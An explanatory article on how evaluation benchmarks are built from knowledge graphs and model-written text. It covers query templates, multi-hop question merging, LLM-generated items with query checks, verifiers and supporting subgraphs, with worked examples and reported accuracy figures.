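# Building evaluation benchmarks from knowledge graphs and language-model-written contexts

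## Knowledge graphs, benchmarks and why they are combined

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with recorded answers, which researchers use to measure and compare computer systems. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, people used to write most of these questions by hand. Many builders now automate much of that work by taking facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, and joining several of them into one question. Often a language model also writes the documents or the story in which the tested model has to find the evidence. The path through the graph then records how to get from the evidence to the answer.

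### What a test item contains

Such a process can produce the question "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" Reynolds, a Canadian actor, was born in Vancouver, which is named after George Vancouver, an 18th-century British naval officer. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) use this example in *SYNTHWORLDS* to explain how they built a benchmark in two parallel versions, one with real names and one with invented ones.

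In *CBench*, Orogat, Liu and El-Roby (2021) define a benchmark over a knowledge graph as a set of questions in ordinary language, a set of gold answers and, optionally, a set of formal queries that return those answers. A gold answer is the answer the benchmark counts as correct, though it is not always true. It can be a list, since many questions have several right answers. Tests for language models often add a context, which is the documents or story that the model gets as evidence.

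The last part is the scoring rule. The strictest common one is exact match, which gives credit only when the model's answer is the same string as the gold answer. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of tests for models that look up facts in a knowledge graph, shows how harsh this can be. One widely used dataset contains the question "What is the Australian dollar called?" with "AUD" as the gold answer, so a model that answers "Australian dollar" scores zero.

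Gu and colleagues use a more lenient measure, the F1 score, which is based on shared words. Let p be the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the gold answer, and r the share of words in the gold answer that also occur in the model's answer. The score is 2pr/(p + r). If the gold answer is "George Vancouver", the answer "Captain George Vancouver" has p = 2/3 and r = 1, so it scores 0.8, while exact match would score it 0. But F1 can also be too lenient. A model that stops halfway and answers "Vancouver", meaning the city, has p = 1 and r = 1/2, and still scores 0.67.

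### Triples, hops and queries

Researchers do not agree on one definition of a knowledge graph. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, a long tutorial on the subject, settle on an inclusive one: a graph of data about the real world in which the points stand for entities and the links between them stand for relations. An entity can be a person, a city, a film or a company. Each link is one fact, and its usual written form is a triple of subject, relation and object. The running example needs two:

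- (Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver)
- (Vancouver, named after, George Vancouver)

The order matters because the city is named after the man, not the other way round. Names alone would also be ambiguous, since a city, an island and a naval officer all share the name "Vancouver". Wikidata, the largest open graph, therefore gives each entity its own identifier. The singer Elvis Presley is Q303, and his album "Elvis Presley" is Q610926.

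Each triple on its own yields an easy question. "Where was Ryan Reynolds born?" and "Who is the city of Vancouver named after?" each take one hop, which is one step along a relation. Gu and colleagues had a language model merge the two into the longer question, which takes two hops and is therefore a multi-hop question. Ryan Reynolds is the seed entity, which is named in the question and is where the search starts. Vancouver is the bridge entity, which links the two facts. The question has to leave it out, because otherwise answering would require only the second fact. The two triples together form the supporting subgraph, the smallest set of triples from which the gold answer follows. The reasoning chain is these triples in order, from Reynolds to the city and from the city to the officer.

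Some questions combine separate facts instead of following a chain. "Which actor born in Vancouver played the lead in *Deadpool*?" has two seed entities, the city and the film, each one hop from Reynolds. The difficulty is finding the one person who fits both facts. Vancouver, which was the bridge in the first question, is a seed here.

A program can answer such questions if someone puts them in a formal language. The standard one for graphs of this kind is SPARQL. With readable names in place of identifiers, the query for the running example is:

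```
SELECT ?namesake WHERE {
  Ryan_Reynolds   place_of_birth   ?city .
  ?city           named_after      ?namesake .
}
```

The words with question marks are variables. The database finds every way to replace the variables with entities so that all the resulting triples are in the graph (Hogan and colleagues). Here ?city can only be Vancouver, so ?namesake must be George Vancouver. If the graph listed two namesakes, the query would return both. SPARQL can also filter, count and combine patterns. An example query in *CBench* finds companies that have more than a million employees or were founded in Beijing. On a small piece of one graph, it returns Indian Railways and Lenovo.

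A query returns the correct answer according to the graph, which may not be the correct answer in the world. Builders of large graphs rarely claim to have recorded everything, so a missing triple does not mean that the fact is false. Hogan and colleagues give the example of a tourism graph with no flight link between two Chilean cities. There may be no flight, or nobody may have entered it.

### The graphs that builders use

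Most of the benchmarks use one of four public graphs, of which Freebase was the first to become popular. According to *Freebase-triples* (2017), a guide to its data files, Metaweb launched Freebase in 2007 as a database that anyone with a free account could edit, and Google bought Metaweb in 2010, when Freebase held 12 million entities. Google used Freebase for the fact panels in its search results. In December 2014 the Freebase community learned that the service would close, and the site shut down on 2 May 2016, though some papers give the year as 2015. Benchmarks built on Freebase therefore use old copies of the data.

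DBpedia, which also dates from 2007, uses software to extract facts from Wikipedia, mainly from infoboxes, the summary panels beside many articles. Suchanek, Alam and colleagues (2023) note in *YAGO 4.5* that DBpedia prioritizes collecting many facts over ensuring that all of them are correct, and that its data are not fully consistent as a result.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, launched Wikidata in 2012. Volunteers edit it, and it took over content from Freebase. Suchanek and colleagues report that it has more than 100 million entities and about 1.4 billion facts. They also say that having so many editors makes it messy. For example, it records "method" as a kind of "technique" and "technique" as a kind of "method". *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how such databases are built, describes a similar problem with Paris, which is placed in 60 classes, most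 of them uninformative.

YAGO is an attempt to tidy up Wikidata. The project goes back to 2008, and its recent versions take entities and facts from Wikidata but sort them into a small, hand-picked set of top-level classes based on Schema.org, a vocabulary that web companies developed for labelling pages. The YAGO team also enforces logical constraints, which Wikidata defines but does not enforce. Version 4.5 is logically consistent and has 132 million facts, less than a tenth as many as Wikidata.

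### Why start from a graph, and why add text

Writing good questions by hand is slow. QALD, an evaluation campaign that started in 2011, relied on experts to write its questions. By Orogat and colleagues' count, its ninth edition had 408 questions, of which 6 were new and the rest came from earlier editions. By contrast, Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, had a language model write questions from pieces of Wikidata and ended up with 32,099.

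A graph also lets the builder choose roughly how hard a question is. The questions of Cattaneo and colleagues involve up to five hops and up to five seed entities, in 27 different arrangements, so a researcher can see at which arrangement a model starts to fail. They capped each question at six triples because longer ones became convoluted and hard to phrase naturally. The number and arrangement of hops is still a crude measure of difficulty, as they acknowledge. It ignores how ambiguous a relation is and how many links an entity has, even though finding a person's one birthplace is easier than picking the right film from an actor's forty.

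Perhaps the biggest advantage of using a knowledge graph is that a computer can work out the answers, so the builder can rerun the queries when the facts change. Cattaneo and colleagues generated their candidate questions from an older extract of Wikidata, then ran the queries against a copy dated 20 July 2025, removed the questions that depended on stale facts and updated the answers to the rest. Someone would have had to look up each answer again if they had been written by hand.

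None of this requires a written context. A researcher can give a model only the Reynolds question, as a closed-book test of what it can answer from memory or by guessing, or let the model search the graph. But much of the work people want from language models involves finding the right page in a large collection and combining it with another page that uses different words, and a set of triples does not test that kind of reading.

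So builders turn the triples back into prose. Gu and colleagues took a connected piece of Wikidata and had a language model write more than 6,000 documents from it, each about one entity. They then tested models with no documents, with search over the whole collection (either once or repeatedly as the model reasoned), and with the two to four documents needed plus enough irrelevant ones to make ten. If a model does badly when it has to search but well when it is given the right documents, the problem was the search. An oracle test supplies only the needed evidence, to check whether the question can be answered at all.

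Existing text, such as Wikipedia articles, could be used instead, but the builder would not know everything it contains. When the documents are written from triples, the builder has a list of which facts should be in which document. Gu and colleagues used that list to pick questions whose steps each draw on a different document, so a model needs more than one document to follow the whole chain.

### From search suggestions to language models

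The earliest influential datasets relied on people at nearly every step. For WebQuestions (2013), researchers collected questions from Google's search suggestions and paid crowd workers to answer them using Freebase. Most of these questions take a single hop to answer, roughly like the ones people type into a search box. For SimpleQuestions, annotators wrote 108,442 questions, each about a single Freebase fact they were given. WebQSP (2016) later filtered and refined WebQuestions, and ComplexWebQuestions, or CWQ (2018), extended and combined the WebQSP queries to create harder questions.

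LC-QuAD (2017) automated more of the process. Its builders started from query templates over DBpedia and automatically converted them into formulaic questions, which people then rewrote in natural English. The resulting dataset has 4,998 questions, each paired with a query. By then Freebase had closed, and most new datasets used DBpedia or Wikidata, but the older ones stayed in use. Zhang and colleagues, who also checked 16 datasets by hand, found around 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 that still used WebQSP, CWQ or both to test systems.

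Benchmark builders started using language models only recently. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of 10,787 questions in which a model determines how far to explore the graph around a starting entity, then writes the question, the answer and the query. Dynamic-KGQA, from the same year, uses YAGO. The role of the query has also changed. LC-QuAD derived each question from a query, whereas Zhang and colleagues and Cattaneo and colleagues have the model write both and run the query to catch the model's mistakes.

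### How an item can fail

An item can fail in three ways, and nothing prevents one item from having more than one of these faults.

A benchmark item has a wrong answer when its gold answer is not true and complete. For example, if someone had entered Victoria as Reynolds's place of birth, a query for the person his birthplace is named after would return Queen Victoria, and the benchmark would mark the correct answer, "George Vancouver", as a mistake.

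A question has a shortcut when a model can reach the gold answer without the reasoning the builder wanted to test. For example, if George Vancouver is the only person in the supplied documents who gave his name to a city, a model can select him without identifying where Reynolds was born.

It also suffers from leakage when the item or the facts it tests were in the model's training data. A model trained on text about Reynolds's birthplace and the origin of the city's name may answer from memory, without being given a document.

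## From graph to question and answer

Benchmark builders turn triples into questions in four main ways. Some write a formal query first and then rephrase it as a natural-language question. Some join several one-fact questions into a longer one. Others have a language model read part of the graph and write the question, answer and query together. The rest pick the answer first and then collect clues that lead to it.

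### Starting from a query

A query template is a query with gaps. For the Reynolds question, the gap is the person whose birthplace has a namesake. A program can fill the gap with anyone in the graph who qualifies, run the query and store the result as the gold answer, leaving only the wording of the question to be written.

LC-QuAD was built this way, and so was its successor LC-QuAD 2.0 (2019), for which paid crowd workers worded about 24,000 queries as questions. GrailQA (2020), which uses Freebase, shows another advantage of having the query first. A query lists every relation it needs, so the builders could sort their test questions into those that resemble the training questions, those that combine familiar relations in a new way, and those that use relations that never occur in training. ComplexWebQuestions saved work by building on the WebQSP queries, but Zhang and colleagues found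 that it had much the same faults as WebQSP, plus new ones from the added complexity.

With this method, the gold answer always matches the graph, but the question may not be worth asking. One query in LC-QuAD 2.0 looks for the opposite of whatever the "figure of the Earth" is a manifestation of. Handwritten datasets can avoid this, but they tend to be small. *QAWiki*, by Moya Loustaunau and Hogan, presents one with 526 questions, 518 of which have a query.

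Language models have made it much easier to word the questions. *Q-NL Verifier* (Schwabe, Siebel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the identifiers in a query with readable names, adds a short description of each entity and relation, and shows the model four worked examples. The model writes a question and then gets a second prompt to improve it. One query counts the winners of the 24 Hours of Le Mans, a car race. The model's first attempt was "How many times has the 24 Hours of Le Mans won a victory?" and its second was "How many victories have been achieved in the 24 Hours of Le Mans?" The second is much better but arguably still wrong, because the query counts a driver who has won nine times only once.

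Schwabe and colleagues checked the wordings of 300 queries from LC-QuAD 2.0 by hand. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 97% right, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 88% and a small Llama 3 model 61%. Only 60% of the dataset's own wordings, which the crowd workers wrote, were right. If the checkers accepted questions like the one about Le Mans, the true figures are a bit lower, but such mistakes would not explain the large gap between GPT-4o and the crowd workers.

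### Joining one-fact questions

A builder can also write a separate question for each triple and then merge them, as Gu and colleagues did for the Reynolds question. To merge two questions, the builder replaces the name of the bridge entity in one, Vancouver, with a description taken from the other, "the city where Ryan Reynolds was born". MuSiQue (2022), a widely used dataset, builds its two- to four-hop questions from one-fact questions in this way.

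The replacement is unambiguous only if the description fits exactly one entity. Let R₁(s) be the set of entities reached from the seed s by the first relation, and R₂(b) the set reached from a bridge entity b by the second. The full answer is the union of R₂(b) over every b in R₁(s). Reynolds has one birthplace, so the answer stays short. But he has acted in dozens of films, so "Who directed the film starring Ryan Reynolds?" has dozens of right answers. The builder has to record all of them or narrow the description, for instance by adding the film's year and the character's name.

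Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they built ChemComp, a chemistry benchmark with 1,188 questions. For each triple, they had a language model write a question that gives the relation and the object and whose answer is the subject. In the Reynolds example, this would mean asking "Who was born in Vancouver?" instead of "Where was Ryan Reynolds born?" A model added details to questions that were too vague, and another model then merged the questions.

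Chemists accepted only 5% of the questions at first. After the team refined the pipeline over three rounds of expert feedback, the chemists accepted 108 of 120. Most of the questions they still rejected had several valid answers, and questions with more hops were more often poor. One would expect this if each hop adds another chance of a second valid answer. If that chance were 4% per hop, about 4% of one-hop questions and 15% of four-hop questions would have more than one valid answer.

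### Having a language model write the whole item

KGQAGen, the pipeline behind the dataset by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to choose a question based on a piece of Wikidata, and the difficulty is in selecting that piece.

Selecting everything within two or three hops of the seed entity quickly brings in too many entities. If every entity had just 15 neighbours, three hops would reach up to 15 + 225 + 3,375 = 3,615 entities. The number grows even faster in real graphs because some entities have a huge number of links. Norway is a neighbour of the Nobel Prize, and also of Norwegian towns, politicians and ski jumpers. One more hop from Norway adds thousands of facts, which are too many to process efficiently and mostly have nothing to do with the prize. A program could limit the size by stopping after one or two hops or by following a few random paths, but it might still include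 irrelevant entities, such as a ski jumper.

KGQAGen instead has the model pick the entities to explore, and adds only a small random sample of facts about each. The 16,000 seed entities come from Wikipedia's Vital Articles, a list of important topics. Zhang and colleagues use the Nobel Prize as their example of a seed. An item could develop from it like this (the steps after the first are invented):

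1. The program samples about 15 neighbours of the Nobel Prize, among them Alfred Nobel, the Nobel Peace Prize and Norway.
2. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checks whether these facts support a clear question that takes at least two hops. They do not, so it names entities to explore. Its instructions favour specific entities over broad ones, and it picks Alfred Nobel over Norway.
3. The program samples 10 to 15 neighbours of Alfred Nobel. One of the new triples is (Alfred Nobel, father, Immanuel Nobel).
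4. GPT-4.1 now finds the facts sufficient. In a single output it writes the question "Who was the father of the man the Nobel Prize is named after?", the answer "Immanuel Nobel", the supporting subgraph of two triples and the query below.
5. The program runs the query on Wikidata and gets Immanuel Nobel. This matches the model's answer, so the item goes into the dataset.

```
SELECT ?father WHERE {
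  Nobel_Prize   named_after   ?person .
  ?person       father        ?father .
}
```

If the query's result differs from the model's answer, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites the query and the program tries again, up to three times. The program discards items that still fail. Of 15,451 generated items, 10,787 (about 70%) passed. Some of the discarded items may have been good questions whose queries neither model could write correctly, so the remaining items probably lean towards questions with simpler queries.

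The repair step changes the query but never the answer, which is a weakness because the model was given only a sample of the facts. Suppose the question is "Who were the brothers of the man the Nobel Prize is named after?" and the sample contains only one of them, Ludvig. The model records "Ludvig Nobel" as the full answer, but the query also returns Robert and Emil. GPT-4o-mini could make the query match the answer by adding a condition that only Ludvig meets. The item would then pass with an incomplete answer. This probably does not happen often, since Zhang and colleagues found that 96% of a sample of 300 items were correct.

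The check also compares the query only with the answer, not with the question. Suppose the model had written "Whose father was the man the Nobel Prize is named after?" in step 4. This reads as well as the original question, but it asks for Alfred Nobel's children, and he had none. The query and the recorded answer are unchanged, so the item passes, and a tested model that correctly answers "nobody" scores zero.

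### Choosing the answer first

In *DRBENCHER*, Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026) compute the answer before generating the question. Their questions require both web browsing and calculation, and cover biochemistry, finance, geophysics, history and computer security.

The program first searches Wikidata for mountains with a recorded elevation. It picks Fuji, collects two-hop chains that start there, and chooses a formula that fits the available data, in this case one for air pressure at a given altitude. Applying the formula to Fuji's elevation gives the gold answer. A language model then writes one clue from each chain, favoring unusual facts. The program rejects clues that are not in the chain or that the relevant Wikipedia article does not support, and at least three clues from different chains must pass. Finally, the model writes a question that describes the mountain without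 naming it and asks for the result of the calculation.

The program then recomputes each answer and drops questions that are ambiguous or that contain the entity's name or the answer. It also drops questions that the generating model can often solve from memory, then those the model can often solve with a browser, databases and a Python interpreter. Finally, it removes near-duplicates.

No language model helps produce the gold answer, which is the main strength of this approach. But the answer depends on the formula as well as the data. A simple formula that assumes a constant air temperature of 15 °C gives a pressure of about 64.8 kilopascals at Fuji's summit. The standard atmosphere, a model in which the air gets colder with height, gives about 63.5. The two results differ by about 2%, which is also the margin of error the scoring allows. Unless the question makes clear which formula to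 use, a sound calculation can fall just outside that margin.

Human reviewers found 268 of the 354 generated questions valid, or 76%. Of the 86 faulty ones, 30 were based on outdated or wrong data, including 22 in finance, where company figures change every quarter. Another 24 had descriptions that were ambiguous or fitted more than one entity. This validity rate is rather uncertain. On the 159 questions that Lee and colleagues used to measure agreement, two reviewers agreed 76% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.30. Values below 0.667 are considered unreliable, so the first author made the final decisions.

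The difficulty filter may also have raised the share of faulty questions. If the gold answer is wrong, the generating model will almost never "solve" the question, so the filter keeps it as hard. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 candidates have a wrong gold answer, and the model solves 60% of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones. The filter then keeps all 10 faulty questions but only 36 of the 90 sound ones, which raises the faulty share from 10% to about 22%. Any filter that removes questions a model answers "correctly" has this effect to some degree.

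Lee and colleagues tested six models on the 268 valid questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, identified the right entity in 86% of cases but gave the right final answer in only 20%. The most common failure in every model was using a wrong or approximate figure, such as a population recalled from memory. Arithmetic mistakes were rare. Some of the figures may have been correct for a different year than the one in the database, so the 20% probably understates what the model can do.

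### Graphs extracted from documents

Public graphs like Wikidata leave out most of what is in contracts, company files and recent news. To cover this material, some benchmark builders make their own graph from a set of documents and generate questions from it. Every fact then comes from a real passage, so nobody has to write a context. But the builders can't rely on a graph that many people have already corrected.

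*GRADE* (Lee, Kwon and Jin, 2025) tests systems that search documents before answering. It builds its knowledge graph from news articles published between July 2024 and April 2025. A classifier removes sentences that express opinions. A language model rewrites each remaining sentence so that it makes sense on its own, and the resulting claims become triples.

These triples form chains only if the program recognises when two of them mention the same entity, even when articles name it differently. The program therefore groups related claims, and a language model looks within each group for names that mean the same thing. It merges exact equivalents, such as "USA" and "United States". For names equivalent only in context, such as "the Biden administration" and "the U.S. government", it keeps both entities and copies the links of each to the other. The program then samples 400 paths for each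 length from two to five hops and makes the last entity on each path the answer. About half are left after a check for ambiguous questions.

Many questions would not exist without this matching. In health news, 51% of the two-hop questions and 74% of the five-hop questions depend on it. In sports news, the shares are 20% and 37%. Wrong matches can therefore affect more than a few questions. In the Biden example, an error could arise because Biden left office in January 2025, in the middle of the period the articles cover. If a group included claims from before and after that date, and the program copied links between the two names, it could record a Trump administration decision as a fact about the Biden administration. Matching only within groups of related claims makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

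Lee, Kwon and Jin acknowledge that the language models may invent facts or match entities inconsistently. Even their published examples have problems. One triple, (human spillover cases, will persist, bird flu (h5n1)), does not express a relation between two things. Another example joins the fact that the actor Matthew Perry had elevated ketamine levels in his blood to the fact that elevated ketamine levels led to respiratory depression. The question is what condition Perry experienced "due to elevated ketamine levels in his blood". This wording names the bridge entity, so the second fact is enough to answer the question, although it counts as two-hop.

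GRADE sorts questions by the number of hops and by how hard the evidence is to find, defined as 1 minus the lowest similarity between the question and any passage it needs. It uses the lowest similarity because missing a single passage breaks the chain of reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gets 22% of the easiest health questions wrong and 64% of the hardest. Much of this increase probably reflects real difficulty, but questions with more hops also depend more on automatic matching, so part of it may come from faulty items.

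Having people build the graph avoids some of these errors. *KG-MuLQA* (Tatarinov, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) used 170 credit agreements, which are loan contracts that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The contracts average about 84,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three annotators marked the people, organisations, roles and locations in each contract and the relations between them. Agreement between the annotators reached 81% by the final round. A program turned each contract's annotations into a graph and queried it to fill question templates, producing 20,139 questions.

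Templates work better here than on Wikidata, because the graph has few kinds of relation and the builders can write a sensible template for each. Tatarinov and colleagues give every question a difficulty level L = H + P + S, where H is the number of hops, P is 1 if the question allows several answers and 0 otherwise, and S is the number of set operations, such as "both" or "but not". "What is the position of Jane Smith?" has L = 1. "What positions does Jane Smith hold that Richard Roe does not?" has one hop, several possible answers and two set operations, so L = 4. Much harder combinations are rare in real contracts, because hardly anyone holds three different positions.

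Questions with "not" are risky on an incomplete graph like Wikidata. A contract is a closed document, so if the annotators were thorough, any position missing from the graph is also missing from the contract. But if they overlooked one of Roe's positions, the answer to the question about Smith and Roe could be wrong.

Among the 16 models Tatarinov and colleagues tested, the highest F1 score was 0.67 on the easy questions (L = 1) and 0.37 on the hard ones (L = 5). Some of the difficulty comes from facts that the contracts convey without stating them in a sentence. For example, a human reader can infer from a person's name in a company's signature block that the person represents the company. On the hard questions, models did slightly better with the full contract than with only the relevant passages, and Tatarinov and colleagues suspect that such layout cues are part of the reason. An oracle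 test, which gives models only the relevant passages, can therefore leave out evidence that the annotators used.

### When the question and the query disagree

Mismatches like the one in the Nobel example occur in practice. Schwabe and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors in the model-written questions reverse a relation. One query is for a body of water that borders the Aleutian Islands and that the Los Angeles River flows into. The answer is the Pacific Ocean. GPT-4o wrote a fluent question that has the ocean flowing into the river, asking which body of water there "is a tributary of the Los Angeles River".

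Another common error comes from the way Wikidata stores dates. To record when a marriage ended, Wikidata adds an extra node for the marriage and attaches the date to it. A query about the end of the singer Alla Pugacheva's marriage to Mykolas Orbakas therefore has a variable for the marriage. Gemini treated this variable as a person and wrote "When did Alla Pugacheva's spouse's relationship with Mykolas Orbakas end?"

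Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian had reviewers check the DRBencher questions, and the reviewers found 19 errors where a model had overstated or invented a fact. Seven were in biochemistry, where Wikidata has a relation for the organisms in which a compound has been found. The model worded this as "produced by", although an organism can contain a compound that it did not make. In four other questions, the model left out the middle of a chain of facts. For example, Wikidata places the Nufenen Pass in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps, but the model wrote that the pass itself borders the Uri Alps. These mistakes got through even though the program had checked each clue against both the graph and Wikipedia.

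Schwabe and colleagues built a verifier to detect such mismatches automatically. It is a small language model that reads a query and a question and scores how well they match, from 0 to 1. They trained it on about 6,000 queries. For each query, a larger model wrote a correct question and a near miss with almost the same words but a different meaning. Using random questions as the wrong examples would have made the training too easy, since the verifier could have spotted them just by comparing names.

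They tried two designs. One turns the query and the question into separate lists of numbers and compares these, while the other reads both texts together. The second design filtered more effectively. The table shows what happened when they used it to remove every question with a score below 0.6:

| Who wrote the questions | Correct before | Correct after | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (LC-QuAD 2.0) | 60% | 81% | 43% |
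| Llama 3 | 61% | 91% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 93% |

The filter helps most when many of the questions are wrong. Out of 300 crowd-written questions, it removed roughly 95 of the 120 wrong ones, but also about 75 of the 180 right ones. It removed around 21 of GPT-4o's questions, of which only three or four were wrong. A builder with plenty of spare questions may accept losing some correct ones, but about two-thirds of the errors in GPT-4o's questions remain.

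The verifier also has known weaknesses. It often gives high scores to questions based on a misreading of a date structure, like the one about Pugacheva's marriage, and it rejects some correct questions because they paraphrase an entity's name. A correct wording of the "figure of the Earth" query scored 0.04 because it described the entities instead of naming them. Schwabe and colleagues suggest giving the verifier the same descriptions that the question writer gets and training it on more queries with date structures.

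One could also have a model translate the question back into a query and check whether the two queries return the same answer. This direction is harder, though. GPT-4o-mini got only 43% of such translations right with examples in its prompt, and 88% after Schwabe and colleagues trained it on 500 of their generated pairs. Training it on pairs that had passed the verifier raised this to 89%. A check that is wrong in one case out of nine would flag far more good questions than bad ones in a set like GPT-4o's, where only 3% are wrong. Newer models are probably better at this, which would make the method more useful than it was in early 2025.

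## Recording the reasoning behind an answer

A gold answer alone doesn't show where a model went wrong, so many benchmark builders also record a reasoning chain. This term can refer to a path through the graph from a seed entity to the answer, a supporting subgraph, or a prose explanation, which a language model usually writes.

For the question about Ryan Reynolds's birthplace, the path and the supporting subgraph contain the same two triples. They differ for the question "Which actor born in Vancouver played the lead in *Deadpool*?" One path leads from Vancouver to Reynolds and another from the film to Reynolds. Both consist of true facts and end at the right answer, but the path from Vancouver is not enough to identify Reynolds because thousands of people were born there. The supporting subgraph identifies him by including both triples.

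A program can check a path by looking up each triple in the graph. This guarantees that the links exist and lead to the answer, but they may have nothing to do with the question. To check a supporting subgraph, the program runs the item's query as a CONSTRUCT query, which returns the triples that satisfied it. If the recorded triples are among them, the query uses those facts, but it may still not match the question.

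No query can check a prose explanation. A model could write that Reynolds was born in Victoria, that Victoria is on Vancouver Island, and that the island is named after George Vancouver. George Vancouver is the right answer, so a check of the answer alone would accept this explanation, even though it gives the wrong birthplace and switches from a city to an island.

### How SynthKGQA records the evidence

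Cattaneo and colleagues used their pipeline, SynthKGQA, to make GTSQA (Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Question Answering), a dataset in which every item comes with its supporting subgraph.

SynthKGQA starts at a random entity in an extract of Wikidata from 2015 and adds one neighbour at a time until it has a connected sample, typically of 20 to 100 triples. Unlike KGQAGen, it makes these choices at random, though it favours entities with few links so that hubs like Norway are less likely to dominate the sample. An entity with d links gets the weight e^(1/d). This preference is mild, since an entity with a single link is only about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as a hub with thousands. When SynthKGQA adds an entity, it also adds all the links between that entity and those already in the sample, which makes questions with several seed entities possible.

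GPT-4.1 then receives the sample and the number of triples to use. It returns a question, the seed entities, the answer, the triples it relied on and a query. One example in its instructions is "In which country did Francisco José Fernandes Costa die?" The supporting subgraph has two triples, one linking Costa to Figueira da Foz, where he died, and one linking Figueira da Foz to Portugal.

Next, the program runs the query. It keeps the item only if the results include GPT-4.1's answer and the facts the query used include every triple and seed entity that GPT-4.1 listed. It discards items that fail rather than repairing them. Only 10% to 25% of the candidates reach the final dataset, compared with about 70% for KGQAGen, although SynthKGQA also rejects items for other reasons, such as outdated facts.

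The program keeps every answer that the query returns, which avoids the problem of the missing Nobel brothers. One question asks who directed the Italian film, originally in French, that is based on Alexandre Dumas's novel *The Vicomte of Bragelonne*. GPT-4.1's input included only one such film, by Fernando Cerchio. The program ran the query on the July 2025 copy of Wikidata and also found one by Henri Decoin, so both directors count as correct.

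Finally, another language model rewords the question. It turned "the mother of the spouse of Ruprecht V of Nassau" into the much more natural "Ruprecht V of Nassau's mother-in-law". But this step comes after the query check, so the check can't catch mistakes made in rewording. One of the published examples originally asked for a baseball film that Clarence Brown produced, and the reworded version asks for one he directed. The film is presumably *Angels in the Outfield* (1951), which Brown both produced and directed. The gold answer is still right, but the recorded triple about the producer no longer supports the question.

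The dataset also records the shape of each supporting subgraph. Two questions have the same shape if their subgraphs match apart from names, relations and arrow directions, with each node labeled only as a seed, an answer or an intermediate node. For example, the Reynolds question has the same shape as "Who composed the anthem of Tuvalu?"

Some of the 27 shapes in GTSQA are much more common than others. About half of the 30,477 training questions have a single seed entity and one or two hops. Ten shapes have fewer than 30 questions each, and only seven questions need five hops. The test set of 1,622 questions is more balanced and contains only questions that need all their seed entities. It covers 14 shapes, eight of which do not occur in training, so researchers can test how a system handles unfamiliar shapes.

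Three annotators from outside the project reviewed 150 of the test questions, with two annotators per question. Cattaneo and colleagues picked five questions of each shape and another 80 at random. The annotators rated how fluent and how clear each question was, and judged whether it matched its query, which they saw as a diagram. On each criterion, both annotators found about 92% of the questions acceptable, and they never both raised a serious objection to the same question.

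The two annotators disagreed about whether 11 of the questions matched their queries, which weakens this last result. The share of mismatches in the sample could range from close to zero, if none of the objections were justified, to about 7%, if all were. The annotators also did not check whether the facts were true, which depends on Wikidata.

### Why the shortest path is a poor substitute

Supporting subgraphs are useful for training as well as testing. Many systems that answer questions from a graph have a retriever, which picks the triples to show to a language model. To train one, developers need examples of the right triples. Earlier datasets did not provide these examples, so developers commonly used all the shortest paths between the seed entities and the answer instead.

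Cattaneo and colleagues show that the shortest path from a question's subject to its answer can misrepresent the reasoning. Their example is the question "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?" The correct path has three hops, from Gregory to his son Vrtanes, from Vrtanes to his son Husik, and from Husik to "saint". But Gregory is also a saint, so the shortest path is a single link from him to "saint". A retriever trained on that path learns to look up Gregory's status instead of Husik's.

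The question about Costa has the same flaw. He was a Portuguese citizen, so one link connects him to Portugal that has nothing to do with his death. A retriever that learned to look up citizenship when asked where someone died would find the wrong country for many emigrants.

There can also be many equally short paths, most of them irrelevant. The table gives averages for the GTSQA test questions:

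| Hops | Triples in the supporting subgraph | Triples on shortest paths | Share of shortest-path triples that are in the supporting subgraph | Share of the supporting subgraph that is on shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 91% | 100% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 53% | 90% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 46.3 | 30% | 55% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 100.4 | 13% | 27.5% |

The four-hop row covers only 50 questions. Its 13% is an average over questions, so a question with five shortest-path triples counts as much as one with 300. Of all the triples pooled together, only about 1% belong to a supporting subgraph.

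Low overlap does not always mean bad reasoning. One question asks which country is home to the administrative region that includes Nieuw-Weerdinge, a Dutch village. The recorded chain goes through the municipality of Emmen, but Wikidata also links the village directly to the Netherlands, which answers the question just as well. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-4o-mini could answer the questions using only the triples on the shortest paths. It had answered all of them correctly when given the supporting subgraphs, but with the shortest paths its accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops grew. The irrelevant triples, rather than the missing ones, may have caused some of this drop.

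They also trained three existing retrievers twice, once on shortest paths and once on supporting subgraphs, and had GPT-5-mini answer the test questions from the triples that each retriever found. The gains in correctly answered questions ranged from 4% to 14% in relative terms:

| Retriever | How it works | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on supporting subgraphs | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
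| SR | Predicts a path one relation at a time | 45.3% | 51.8% | 14% |
| RoG | Has a language model propose whole sequences of relations | 64.2% | 67.5% | 5% |
| SubgraphRAG | Scores all triples near the seed entities and keeps the top 200 | 75.1% | 78.2% | 4% |

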